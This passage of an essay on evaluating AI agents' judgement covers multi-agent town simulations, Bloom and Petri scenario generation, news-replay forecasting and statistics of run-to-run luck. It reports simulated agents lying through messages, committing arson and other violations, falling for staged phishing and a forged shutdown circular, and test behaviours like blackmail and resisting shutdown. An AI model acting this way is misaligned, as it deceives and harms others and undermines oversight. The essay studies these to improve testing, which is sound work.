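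The Grok agents provide stronger evidence that the other agents in a town affect behaviour. Violations made up 4.6 per cent of their actions in their own town but 0.4 per cent in the mixed one, where they committed ten violations rather than the hundred or so expected at the higher rate. The two towns are not fully comparable, because Grok agents held only three of the ten roles in the mixed town. Roles, or at least individual histories, made a large difference there. Among the three Gemini agents, violations made up 7.8 per cent of Flora's actions but 0.6 per cent of Anchor's. Flora and Mira, the third Gemini agent, committed 91 per cent of all the violations in the town.

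Akkil and colleagues noticed that crime in the mixed town levelled off towards the end, and they suggest that the residents may have developed some restraint. A simpler explanation, given on Emergence AI's web page, is that seven of the ten residents were dead by then. Mira, one of the two main offenders, had been removed after casting the deciding vote against itself.

Emergence AI draws a much stronger conclusion than the paper. Its chief executive, Satya Nitta, says in Verdict's *Autonomous AI needs safeguards beyond model-level guardrails, study finds* that no amount of safeguards inside a model will keep such systems predictable over time. He recommends a separate safety layer that relies on formal verification, or mathematical proof that a system will stay within set limits. As Verdict notes, Emergence AI sells businesses systems for managing agents, so it has a commercial interest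 in this conclusion.

The paper's practical version of the idea is sensible, because an agent's justification for a forbidden action doesn't matter if the software refuses to carry it out. The town would have had no arson if its agents had not been given an arson tool. But this only works for actions that a designer can forbid in advance. The Claude agents lied through the ordinary message tool, which any town needs, and a hospital can't block its purchasing agent from signing contracts. Most bad judgement consists of unwise but permitted actions, and a tester still has to find out how often an agent takes them.

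There has been little independent criticism of the experiment. In *Emergence World*, the AI governance commentator aigovernancelead welcomes it as an advance but lists several limitations: its designed tools and incentives, its small population, results that may be due to chance, and the lack of an outside audit. The writer is not an established authority, but the prompts and the single reported runs support most of these criticisms.

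A second round, which began on 29 June 2026, is better suited to testing judgement. Qubit's *Több AI-ágenst összezártak egy szimulált városban, mire azok felgyújtották a bankot* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, reports that this round had eight towns and newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and that the researchers staged three attacks. On day four they sent phishing messages that promised free credits to agents that ran some code. On day ten they used a forged town hall circular, which claimed that human lawmakers were planning to shut the town down, to see whether agents would check the story before acting. On day 13 agents gained access to a tool for reading each other's private diaries, which was openly described as coming from a hack.

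It is fairly clear what a sensible agent would do in these events, which was not the case in the first round. Qubit reports that agents recognised the phishing as a scam and fell for it anyway, so they would have passed a test that checked only whether they could identify a scam.

### How well do language models stand in for people?

The prompts in Emergence World described each resident as "an advanced AI agent" and named the model behind it, so the residents weren't pretending to be human. No human group lived in the town under the same rules, so the experiment can't show whether people would have behaved better or worse. It is evidence about how AI agents treat each other, which will become more useful as suppliers and customers hand their dealings to their own agents.

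For now, a hospital's agent would mostly deal with people, so a simulator has to imitate them. The main difficulty, which Park and colleagues found in Smallville, is that simulated people can be too agreeable. Other characters kept suggesting things for café owner Isabella's party, such as a Shakespeare reading or a networking event, that didn't match her interests. She rarely refused, and eventually she described herself as very interested in literature. Park and colleagues suspected that this happened because developers train language models to be cooperative and polite, and the models stay that way when they play a character.

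Similar habits could make a simulated customer easier to deal with in other ways. A model playing a customer may explain a complaint in clear, complete sentences, whereas a real customer may leave out the order number and get angry when asked for it. If one model plays every customer, they may all respond to the same apology. An agent gets little practice with these customers at working out what people want or regaining lost trust.

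Researchers often miss these faults because they check whether characters are believable. In Park and colleagues' evaluation, people rated the characters' answers to interview questions as more believable than answers human crowdworkers had written in the same roles. A character can hardly be more humanlike than a human, so the ratings must measure something other than accuracy. Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg reviewed the field in 2025, in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, and found that many studies relied solely on impressions of believability. They thought even the more careful studies didn't establish that a simulation was accurate enough for its purpose.

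In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), Preethi Seshadri and colleagues compared simulated customers with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They used a customer-service test in which an agent handles retail requests and a language model normally plays the customer. The agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Simulated customers overstated the agent's performance on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on the hardest ones, so a tester can't correct the results by subtracting a fixed amount.

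### How an agreeable public rewards a bad decision

Suppose the hospital's agent has to move a clinic with 1,000 patients across town. It can consult the patients first, which costs $300,000 in staff time and delay, or announce the move and apologise afterwards. For simplicity, assume that no patients leave if they are consulted, and that each patient who leaves costs the hospital $1,000.

If only 10 per cent of the simulated patients leave after an unannounced move, the hospital loses $100,000, and skipping the consultation looks $200,000 better. If 40 per cent of real patients would leave, the hospital would lose $400,000, and consulting would have been $100,000 better. The simulator ranks the two decisions in the wrong order, and more runs wouldn't correct that. An agent that keeps notes would also learn from the experience, and might write down that consultation is a waste of money.

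The usual reply is that simulated people don't have to be right individually as long as the group is right on average. There is good evidence for this in some settings. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave each transcript to a language model. The model predicted participants' answers to a large social survey 85 per cent as accurately as the participants themselves reproduced them two weeks later. Luke Hewitt and colleagues, also in 2024, had GPT-4 predict the results of 70 survey experiments in the United States, and its predictions correlated at 0.85 with the measured effects. Predicting experiments is closer to what a simulator has to do, because an experiment measures how people react when something changes.

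A high correlation shows that a model can predict which changes will provoke stronger reactions, but the model may still get the strength of those reactions wrong. If every simulated reaction were exactly a quarter as strong as the real one, the correlation would be perfect and the agent deciding about the clinic would still skip the consultation.

Averages are even less help when people respond to each other. Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) gives an example in which each of 100 people in a square will join a riot once a certain number of others have. One person needs nobody else, one needs one other rioter, one needs two, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, the second follows, and soon all 100 are rioting. But if the person who needs one other rioter is replaced by somebody who needs two, the first person riots alone. The average threshold has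 risen from 49.5 to 49.51, so a survey would hardly distinguish the two crowds. A simulator could match the public's average patience almost perfectly and still fail to predict a boycott.

The direct evidence is also least encouraging on conflict. *Human vs. Machine* (Max Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts in a wargame about a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices broadly agreed with the experts', but differed significantly on particular actions and could be more aggressive. When the models simulated the discussions within a team, the players maintained what the paper calls a "farcical harmony". Telling the models that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the outcome. These were older models, and the fighting in the Grok town shows that newer ones don't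 always get along. But a model can be too harmonious in conversation and too aggressive in its decisions, so the direction of the bias has to be measured for each model and setting.

Simulations of long relationships remain largely untested. The surveys and experiments measure people's answers at one or two moments, and the wargame lasted for a single exercise. None of them shows whether a model-played supplier would still resent a broken promise after two years, or would quietly put the hospital at the back of the queue during a shortage. Emergence World stores labels such as "rival" and a level of trust between agents. These records help a character remember a grudge, but they don't establish that the character acts on it as a person would.

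Rare behaviour is a similar problem. If one supplier in 500 would forge safety certificates, a panel of 50 simulated suppliers will usually contain no forgers, even if the model imitates suppliers perfectly. Asking the model to play a dishonest supplier may not help much if its behaviour changes as little as that of the models in the wargame when they were given extreme characters. It is safer to write the forgery into the simulation, as Emergence World did with its phishing messages, and have the model produce the conversation around it.

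The clinic example also suggests a way to use a simulated public whose accuracy is uncertain. Skipping the consultation is the better choice only if fewer than 30 per cent of patients would leave. Testers therefore only need to know whether the true figure is above or below 30 per cent, and a hospital may be able to tell from the last time it moved a clinic. Without such a record, testers can run the simulation once with a forgiving public and once with an unforgiving one. If the agent does better than the reference policy in both runs, the doubt about people's patience matters less. If it does better in only one, the result depends on an assumption about people that testers can't check with the simulation.

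## Can generated scenarios and replayed events cover more situations?

Running the clinic decision with a forgiving and an unforgiving public tests one choice under two conditions. A purchasing agent will face hundreds of different choices, and one long run shows only those that come up in it. With the same budget, a tester could write many short scenarios and put a failing supplier in 50 of them.

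A short scenario can partly make up for the agent's lack of history by opening with a file about a bad contract. The tester can then see whether the agent repairs the damage. But because the agent didn't choose that contract, the scenario can't show whether it would cling to its own mistake.

### A campaign from start to finish

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that generates scenarios around one behaviour and counts how often a model shows it. Anthropic released it as a companion to Petri, which explores a model's conduct more widely. In May 2026 Anthropic handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that builds AI tests (Mitchell, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, 2026). Bloom now runs on Petri 3, and Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* documents each step.

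The tester begins with a written description of a behaviour. Bloom comes with more than 20, but most concern misconduct such as flattery, blackmail or resisting shutdown. A hospital would have to write its own, one for each kind of judgement it cares about. One might be "commits to a single supplier without checking easily available evidence of its reliability". Others could cover abandoning a plan that has stopped working, or leaving a medical question to a doctor. Everything later in the campaign builds on these descriptions, so it won't test any kind of judgement they leave out.

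A language model then writes the scenarios. Each has a setting, instructions for the tested model, an outline of how the test should go and, for agent tests, one to five tools. In the glove scenario, a ward manager might ask the agent to renew a contract by Friday. The agent can search delivery records, email suppliers and sign orders. The records show three late shipments, but the manager doesn't suggest checking them.

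Next, Bloom can copy each scenario with one small change. A "noise" variation alters something inconsequential, such as the manager's name, which shouldn't change a sound decision. Five scenarios and two variations of each make 15 tests. Another ready-made variation adds emotional pressure, which can include a deadline. The tester has to be careful with that one, because a deadline can be relevant to the decision. If the ward really will run out of gloves on Friday, it may be right to sign with the familiar supplier today.

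A second model, the auditor, plays the manager and the suppliers for up to 15 turns by default. It also makes up what the tools return, so nobody has to write equations for the consequences. Gupta and colleagues needed only a few days to produce tests for four behaviours. But the auditor invents the delivery records as it goes, so it may contradict itself later in the conversation.

A third model, the judge, scores each conversation from 1 to 10 on how strongly the agent showed the behaviour. Gupta and colleagues compared judges' scores with human scores on 40 conversations, and the best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, reached a rank correlation of 0.86. They also instructed models to act out ten odd habits, and Bloom distinguished these models from ordinary ones for nine of the ten. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model did just as much. This is good evidence that the judge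 can recognise a behaviour from a description, but it is harder to establish whether an experienced buyer would agree with the judge that a contract was unwise.

The judge also scores each scenario's realism, and the tester can delete those that score badly. An optional filter checks the auditor's messages during the conversation and sends back any that look implausible to be rewritten. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave the auditor instructions, tool definitions and code from real use, which raised their measure of how well test conversations pass for real ones from 4.6 to 32.8 per cent.

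Filtering for realism can remove the situations that matter most. Before 2020, a scenario in which hospitals all over the world ran short of gloves in the same month would have looked far-fetched. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reports a related problem in which some models didn't notice opportunities for misconduct after its researchers made them less obvious. Such a model gets the same good score as one that notices the opportunity and resists it.

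A hospital should not expect its own failure rate to match a campaign's. Bloom's auditor tries to bring the behaviour about, and the original version stopped as soon as it succeeded. Anthropic warns that absolute scores in Petri depend on the proportion of scenarios that invite a behaviour, which it calls "largely arbitrary". The hospital can use the scores to compare two agents, but it would have to reweight them to predict its own failures.

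### Why a thousand scenarios are not a thousand tests

Suppose a campaign has 20 families of scenarios with 50 variants each. An agent that overlooks the late shipments when the manager is named Alice will probably overlook them when the manager is named Amir, so the second result adds little to the first. The correction for clustered samples, which greatly reduced the number of independent decisions counted in long runs, applies here too.

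*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) derives it for repeated attempts at one question, and the same steps work for a family of variants. If the agent passes with probability *p*, each result has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). Let *r* be the correlation between any two results in a family of *m* variants. The variance of the number of passes is then the sum of *m* variances and *m*(*m* − 1) covariances, each equal to *rp*(1 − *p*):

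*mp*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*m* − 1)*r*]

Independent results would give only *mp*(1 − *p*), so the square bracket shows how much the correlation inflates the variance. If the families are independent of each other, *n* scenarios are worth

n_eff = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. With *r* = 0.5, the 1,000 scenarios are worth 1,000/25.5, or about 39. A clean record on 1,000 independent tests would put the upper bound on the failure rate at 0.3 per cent, whereas 39 tests leave it at about 7 per cent.

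| Families | Variants in each | Scenarios | Independent equivalent if *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 39 |
| 20 | 5,000 | 100,000 | 40 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 182 |
| 500 | 2 | 1,000 | 667 |

A family of variants can't count for more than 1/*r* independent scenarios, which here is two, so writing a hundred times as many variants adds at most one. The tester gains far more by thinking of new families.

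Testers can calculate *r* as the share of the total variance that lies between families, a definition given in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026). If an agent fails half the variants in four of the 20 families and none in the rest, its overall failure rate is 10 per cent, so the total variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The variance of the families' failure rates is 0.04, so *r* is 0.04 / 0.09, or about 0.44.

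The calculation doesn't work when the agent passes every test, because there is no variance to divide up. This is also when the hospital most wants to know how many tests the record is worth. Testers then have to estimate *r* from a weaker agent, or from the judge's scores if those vary. Gupta and colleagues measured the spread of scores within ten families of five variants, and found little where a family's average was very high or very low. This could mean that *r* is high, but scores that average close to 1 on a scale of 1 to 10 can't vary much anyway.

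Published totals can therefore be misleading. In Petri 2.0, Anthropic's researchers collected 1,086 scores for each model by having two auditors run 181 scenarios and three judges score every conversation. More auditors and judges reduce some kinds of error, but the model still faced at most 181 different situations. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for such statistics, cites Miller's 2024 finding that standard errors can more than triple once testers account for repeated samples of the same item. Tripling the standard error has the same effect as running one-ninth as many tests.

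A well-chosen scenario can also provide as much evidence as thousands of ordinary ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an example that fits the hospital. An agent with poor judgement fails a scenario nine times in ten, and a sound agent fails it one time in ten. Passing it once multiplies the odds that an agent is sound by nine. In everyday purchasing, the poor agent might fail once in 1,000 decisions and the sound one once in 2,000. By Kaur's calculation, about 4,400 decisions without a failure would then provide the same evidence. These rates are only illustrative, and a tester rarely knows them in advance. One way to estimate them is to run the scenario on agents with known faults, such as the odd habits in Gupta and colleagues' work.

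### Who thinks of the situations?

If a language model writes the scenarios, the campaign's coverage depends on what that model tends to write. Gupta and colleagues had several models write political questions for a test of bias. GPT-5's questions were mostly neutral, while Grok 4 wrote more Democratic-leaning questions than any other model. A campaign on purchasing might likewise include many factory fires but hardly any suppliers whose gloves get slightly worse each year.

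It is less clear how repetitive models are in general. In *Can LLMs Generate User Stories and Assess Their Quality?* (2025), students and models wrote short statements of what software should do. The students' statements scored 99 per cent for diversity and Claude 3 Sonnet's scored 44 per cent, but that model is now several generations old. A widely cited 2025 paper claimed that models' open-ended answers are so alike that they form an "Artificial Hivemind". In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues found that much of this similarity comes from answering the same question. Some similarity remained after a fairer comparison, and they leave open whether the hivemind is real. They also found that changing the prompt reliably makes answers more varied, which is encouraging for anyone who uses models to write scenarios.

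Repetition gets worse when testers reward a generator for finding failures. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025) reports that test-writing models trained this way tend to settle on a single successful pattern. A hospital could then get 300 examples of the same mistake. Testers of self-driving software deal with this by counting distinct kinds of failure. In *Teach-to-Crash* (2026), the new generator produced 0.90 distinct kinds of collision per scenario, compared with 0.64 and 0.52 for two older ones.

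None of these measures can reveal a situation that the generator never produces. The Good–Turing estimate gives the chance that the next scenario will be of a new kind, based on the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once. If 20 kinds have appeared exactly once in 1,000 scenarios, the chance is about 2 per cent. But the estimate applies only to the kinds of scenario the generator produces, so it could be close to zero even if the generator never produces a glove shortage.

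The hospital therefore needs an outside source of situations. It could ask experienced buyers who haven't seen the campaign to list the hardest decisions they have faced, then count how many the campaign includes. If it includes 30 out of 40, it misses a quarter of them. Anthropic's researchers draw on real incidents and conversations with colleagues when they write scenarios for Petri. They sometimes test drafts on older models, which misbehave more readily. This shows whether a scenario can provoke misbehaviour at all, but it may favour scenarios that elicit older models' mistakes over new ones.

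Blind spots can affect grading as well, because the judge and the tested agent may have learned the same wrong idea. Using several judges helps less when they tend to make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. Judging a purchase is a very different task, and some of these models are old, but the hospital still should not treat nine judges' approval of a contract as nine independent opinions. It should have people check a sample of the conversations, including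 some that every judge approved.

### Replaying the news

Replaying past events avoids the need for a judge to decide who was right, because the tester already knows what happened next. The agent receives information in its original order. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) replayed the news from late December 2025 to 28 March 2026. Agents could search about seven million older articles, and each simulated day added that day's news.

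The agents had to answer 330 questions, such as who would become Nepal's next prime minister. For each question, an agent could name up to five possible answers, give each a probability and revise these until the real answer became known. It saw its score as each question was settled, and it decided when to move on to the next day.

The score is a version of the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts. It simplifies to

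2*p*_true − Σ*p*²

where *p*_true is the probability the agent gave to the correct answer and the sum covers all the answers it named. An agent that is certain and right scores 1, one that is certain and wrong scores −1, and one that makes no forecast scores 0. Giving 60 per cent to a wrong answer and 40 per cent to the right one earns 0.8 − 0.52 = 0.28.

GPT-5.5 did best of the five agents, and the answer it rated most likely was right for 25 per cent of the questions. The questions offered no list of options and Goel and colleagues had removed the easy ones, so this result is better than it sounds. The three open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) scored below zero in their usual harnesses, which is worse than making no forecasts. According to the conference abstract of *FutureSim*, many agents were worse calibrated than a constant predictor. A forecaster is well calibrated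 if events it gives a 30 per cent chance happen about 30 per cent of the time.

Under the scoring formula, an agent with accurate probabilities has an expected score of 2Σ*p*² − Σ*p*², or Σ*p*², because each answer it names proves correct with probability *p*. That can't be negative, however little the agent knows, so a clearly negative average is a sign of overconfidence and not just ignorance. The harness explains part of the negative scores, since the models that had started below zero rose above it when Goel and colleagues gave them a harness designed for forecasting.

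A replay can also show how an agent handles its earlier opinions. When GPT-5.5 considered each question afresh one day before its answer was known, it got 31 per cent right, compared with 25 per cent when it revised its forecasts throughout the three months. In another experiment, all the agents started with the weakest agent's forecasts. None had raised its score to zero by the end, even though they could see that their scores were negative. This is a concern for a hospital that gives its agent a predecessor's files, and a set of unconnected questions wouldn't have revealed it.

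The 330 questions amount to fewer than 330 independent tests, though, because they cover one three-month period and about half concern international politics or war. One surprise in a conflict could make several forecasts wrong at once.

### What the archive can't answer

Suppose a glove maker went bankrupt in March. A replay can score the agent's January forecast of the bankruptcy, but it can't score a January decision to place a very large order with the company, because the order might have prevented the bankruptcy and the archive only records what happened without it. Goel and colleagues chose forecasting because a forecast made inside the replay can't change the events.

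Replaying past events works better when the agent's decisions are too small to have changed them much. One hospital's order hardly affects the world price of a product, so a replay can charge the agent the price from that day. Tests of AI traders on past markets rely on a similar assumption. But if the agent sends an email that nobody sent at the time, the archive has no reply to it. Similarly, if the hospital bought from one supplier, its files show whether that supplier delivered on time, but not whether the other would have.

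A replay can test the beliefs behind a decision. The hospital could take the agent through past purchases, ask each time how likely a late delivery or a price rise was, and compare the answers with the records. An agent whose estimates are badly wrong is unlikely to choose suppliers well, but accurate estimates don't guarantee good choices, because the agent could still take a risk with patients that no doctor would accept.

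### When the agent knows how it ended

A replay tests memory instead of foresight if the model has already read about the outcome. This is called leakage. The main protection is to use only events after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training text ends. Testers can also check for leakage by asking the questions without any news, since a model that does surprisingly well probably remembers the answers. Changing names and dates helps a little, but a model may still recognise a famous event.

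Later information can also reach the agents through the search tool. Goel and colleagues first tried a commercial search service with a date filter. On the simulated 30 January, an agent searched for the favourites in the women's Olympic downhill and found a page dated 9 January that named all three medallists in the February race. Someone had presumably updated the page without changing its date. Goel and colleagues therefore switched to stored copies of news articles, blocked the agents' access to the web and opened each day's folder only when the simulation reached that day. The model that ranks the search results finished training in mid-2025, so its rankings couldn't reflect which articles later proved important.

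The answer to a question may also be clear before the question's date. One draft question was which country a health agency would review alongside the United States in April 2026 over its measles status. GPT-5.5 inferred from public reports that the answer, Mexico, was already clear in November 2025, so Goel and colleagues discarded the question.

The knowledge cutoff also limits how much time a replay can compress. Only the months between the cutoff and the present are safe to use, and a newer model's training data may include the period that FutureSim covers. To replay five years of glove contracts, the hospital would have to include years covered by the model's training data. Its private purchasing records would be safer than the news, because they probably weren't in that data. But an agent buying gloves in a simulated January 2020 will still have learned about the coming pandemic from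 other training text.

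## How much of one simulated result is luck?

An agent that knows nothing about the future can still do well by chance. In CEO-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol finished one run with $11.3 million and went bankrupt in the other two, although Chen and colleagues used the same seed each time. Someone who saw only one run would think GPT-5.6 Sol either an excellent manager or unfit to handle a budget, depending on which run it was.

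### Chance in the world and chance in the agent

Some of the luck in a run comes from random events in the simulator, such as factory fires and surges in demand. The agent adds more, because a language model usually picks each word at random from the most likely candidates. Testers can reduce this randomness by lowering a setting called temperature. At zero, the model should always pick the most likely word, but tiny rounding differences in the computer's arithmetic can still change which word that is.

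In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran 12 combinations of model, harness and temperature ten times each on the same 500 software repair tasks. Each combination's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and setting the temperature to zero didn't remove the gap. In one case, two runs of the same model matched for 93 tokens (words or parts of words), then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run looked in a single file and put its repair in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole directory and solved the task.

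Bjarnason and colleagues expect such differences to grow in longer runs, because each action changes what the agent sees next. They didn't compare runs of different lengths, though GPT-5.6 Sol's three runs are consistent with this idea. But a long simulation may also give an agent time to recover from an early mistake.

To separate the two kinds of chance, a tester can run the agent several times on each of several seeds. Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, divides the variance of the results, *R*, in this way:

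Var(*R*) = σ²_world + σ²_agent

Here σ²_world is the variance between seeds in the agent's average result, and σ²_agent is the average variance among runs on the same seed. Suppose a purchasing agent saves a hospital $300,000 on average in simulated years without a glove shortage and $100,000 in years with one, and the two kinds of year are equally common. Each average is $100,000 from the overall mean of $200,000, so σ²_world is 100² = 10,000 (in thousands of dollars, squared). If runs within each kind of year have a standard deviation of $50,000, σ²_agent is 2,500. The world then accounts for 10,000/12,500, or 80 per cent, of the variance. Sakib calls this fraction the "luck share".

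The remaining 20 per cent comes from variation in the agent itself, which isn't luck in the same sense. If an agent signs a reckless contract in one run out of three, that is a fact about its judgement, and the hospital can't choose which of the three runs it will get. Testers should therefore try to cancel out chance in the simulated world but report how much the agent itself varies.

### Why the best run is a poor guide

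Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol's true success rate is one run in three. A tester who does three runs and reports the best will report a success 1 − (2/3)³, or 70 per cent, of the time. With ten runs the figure rises to 98 per cent, although the agent is no better. A hospital that used the agent would get only one run, with a two-in-three chance of bankruptcy.

Ranking agents by their best run favors erratic ones. If an agent's results follow a normal distribution, the best of three runs is on average 0.85 standard deviations above its mean. For a steady agent that averages $2 million with a standard deviation of $0.2 million, the best run would average about $2.2 million. For an erratic agent that averages only $1 million with a standard deviation of $3 million, it would average about $3.5 million, so the erratic agent would usually rank first.

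In the software tests, one agent solved 34 per cent of the tasks on an average attempt. It solved 53 per cent at least once in five attempts, but only 16 per cent all five times. The 53 per cent figure is useful when a person can look through five drafts and keep the best, which isn't possible with a signed contract.

Three runs are also too few to show how often an agent fails. GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt in two of its three runs, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 9 to 99 per cent for its true bankruptcy rate.

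### What a gap on a leaderboard is worth

Averages are fairer than best runs, but they need many more runs than most testers do. In September 2026, Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2 leaderboard listed Claude Opus 5 at $11,182 ± 2,094 and Claude Opus 4.7 at $10,937 ± 1,181, each over five runs. The leaderboard doesn't label the figure after the ±, which could be the standard deviation (how much single runs differ) or the standard error (how uncertain the average is). With five runs, the standard deviation is about 2.2 (√5) times the standard error.

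If the figures are standard deviations, the standard error of the gap between the two models is

√((2,094² + 1,181²)/5) ≈ $1,075

The gap is $245, or 0.23 standard errors. Testers usually want a gap of at least two standard errors before they call a difference real. If the figures are already standard errors, the gap is only 0.10. Either way, the leaderboard gives no reason to think Claude Opus 5 is better at this task than Claude Opus 4.7.

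The number of runs per model that would settle the question is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ_A² + σ_B²) / δ²

where σ_A and σ_B are the two models' standard deviations and δ is the gap. The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5 per cent level, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap if it is real (the test's "power").

| Gap to detect | Runs per model if ± is a standard deviation | Runs per model if ± is a standard error |
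|---|---|---|
| $245 | 755 | 3,775 |
| $500 | 182 | 908 |
| $1,000 | 46 | 227 |
| $2,000 | 12 | 57 |

These numbers are rough because five runs give a poor estimate of a standard deviation. The true value could be 40 per cent lower or nearly three times as high. Even at the lower end, detecting the $245 gap would take hundreds of runs. One run produces 60 to 100 million tokens, so 755 runs would produce at least 45 billion per model, compared with about 26 billion in Bjarnason and colleagues' entire experiment. A hospital would have little reason to pay for this, since the gap is about 2 per cent of either model's earnings. It would do better to decide beforehand what difference would change its choice, and then do enough runs to detect a difference of that size.

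The meaning of the ± matters at the top of the leaderboard, where GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Opus 5 by $4,333, with a ± of $1,074. If the ± figures are standard deviations, the lead is 4.1 standard errors, which is convincing even with five runs. If they are standard errors, the lead is 1.8 standard errors and could still be chance.

Bjarnason and colleagues publish a table of required runs based on the same formula. With their typical standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36 runs per agent, a 2-point improvement takes nine, and a 5-point improvement takes two. These numbers don't carry over to long simulations, because each of those runs averages over 500 separate tasks, which cancels out much of the luck. A simulated year of vending is a single course of events, and Claude Opus 5's standard deviation would be at least 19 per cent of its average.

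### Luck that every run shares

Running a simulation more times doesn't reduce luck that affects every run. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) introduces rta-bench-1, a test in which agents trade 56 large American stocks through replays of three periods: the crash and recovery of 2020, the falling market of 2022 and the rising market of 2026. Agents start with $100,000 and make a decision every five trading days.

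Two runs of the same model that differed only in the seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. Prices came from the historical record, so the gap came from the agents' own choices. The best and worst models in the 2026 period were only 8.7 points apart. If the results are normally distributed, an average difference of 5.2 points implies a standard deviation of about 4.6. Detecting a 2-point difference between two models would then take over 80 runs of each.

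Those 80 runs would still all go through the same market. In a year when most stocks rise, nearly any agent that buys stocks makes money. Wang therefore estimates how much of each agent's return came simply from what kind of stocks it held:

*r* = α + β₁*f*₁ + β₂*f*₂ + β₃*f*₃ + β₄*f*₄ + ε

Here *r* is the agent's daily return above the interest on safe government debt. The four *f* terms are the returns from holding the whole market and from favouring small companies, growth companies or recent winners. Each β measures how strongly the agent's portfolio followed one of these returns, and ε is the day's unexplained remainder. Alpha (α) is the average return left over, the part that could come from choosing stocks well.

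None of the 91 runs, by six models, had a statistically significant alpha. In the median run, exposure to the market and to these styles explained 78 per cent of the return. The agents may still have had some skill, because a year of trading is too short to detect a small amount of it. For a set of earlier runs, Wang calculated the Sharpe ratio, which divides an agent's return above the safe rate by how much that return fluctuates. The 95 per cent confidence interval was typically 3.9 wide, so an agent with a respectable measured ratio of 1 might have a true ratio anywhere from about −1 to 3. A profit in one of these replays is therefore very weak evidence of skill.

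The choice of stocks can also add luck. Someone who bought equal amounts of all 56 at the start of 2020 would have gained 40 per cent that year, compared with 17 per cent for the S&P 500 index. The test uses companies that are large today, so it leaves out those that have shrunk since 2020.

A simulated business has the same problem. If glove prices happen to fall throughout a simulated year, an agent that never buys ahead will look wise. Running a reference policy on the same seed shows roughly how much any steady buyer would have gained from the falling prices. Finding out whether the agent would ever buy ahead requires other seeds, in which prices rise.

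### Giving two agents the same luck

Running two agents on the same seeds can also make the comparison between them more precise. Statisticians call this method common random numbers. If *A* and *B* are the agents' results, the variance of the difference is

Var(*A* − *B*) = Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2Cov(*A*, *B*)

The covariance, Cov(*A*, *B*), is positive when both agents tend to do well and badly on the same seeds. It is zero when the agents run on separate seeds. The larger the covariance, the more shared luck cancels out when the tester subtracts one result from the other.

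If the ± figures are standard deviations, a correlation of 0.8 between the two Claude models' results on shared seeds would cut the number of seeds needed to detect the $245 gap from 755 to about 240. Even with a perfect correlation, it would take about 109 seeds, because Claude Opus 5's results vary more than Claude Opus 4.7's, and subtracting one model's result from the other's can't remove that extra variation.

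In *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, Sharma (2025) tested the method on a simulated economy of 100 households, comparing tax policies with and without a basic income. Across 22 shared seeds, the correlation between the two policies' results ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. If two agents' results have equal variances and a correlation of ρ, *r* paired runs estimate the difference between the agents as precisely as *r*/(1 − ρ) unpaired runs. At a correlation of 0.9, 44 paired runs are as precise as 440 unpaired ones. In one comparison, basic income reduced wealth inequality by 0.039 on the Gini scale, which runs from 0 to 1, with a paired confidence interval of 0.027 to 0.052. Treating the same runs as unpaired gave an interval from an increase of 0.018 to a reduction of 0.097, which leaves it unclear whether inequality fell.

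Tests of language models will probably show lower correlations than these. Sharma's seeds fixed all the randomness, including in how the simulated government learned its policy, and the two policies differed in only one respect. In a test like CEO-Bench, the seed fixes the randomness in the market but not in the model's output.

Pairing can even make a comparison less precise. An agent that stockpiles gloves does well when prices rise, while one that buys only what it needs each week does well when they fall. Their results could be negatively correlated, so the difference between them would vary more on shared seeds than on separate ones.

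### When the same seed gives different luck

Two agents given the same seed can still face different events. The seed fixes a list of random numbers, and the simulator takes the next one whenever something uncertain happens. Suppose one agent asks a supplier for an extra quote, and the simulator uses a random number to decide whether the supplier replies. Every later event in that agent's run then gets the number that the event after it would have used. The fire that hits supplier 7 in one agent's run may never happen in the other's.

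Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026) illustrate this in *Realizing Common Random Numbers* with a vaccine that doesn't work. Adding it to a simulated epidemic should change nothing. But if the program draws a random number to check whether each vaccinated person escapes infection, all the later draws shift, and different people fall ill. The average over many seeds is still correct, so unpaired comparisons aren't affected. The tester loses the benefit of pairing, though, and can't say what would have happened to a particular person.

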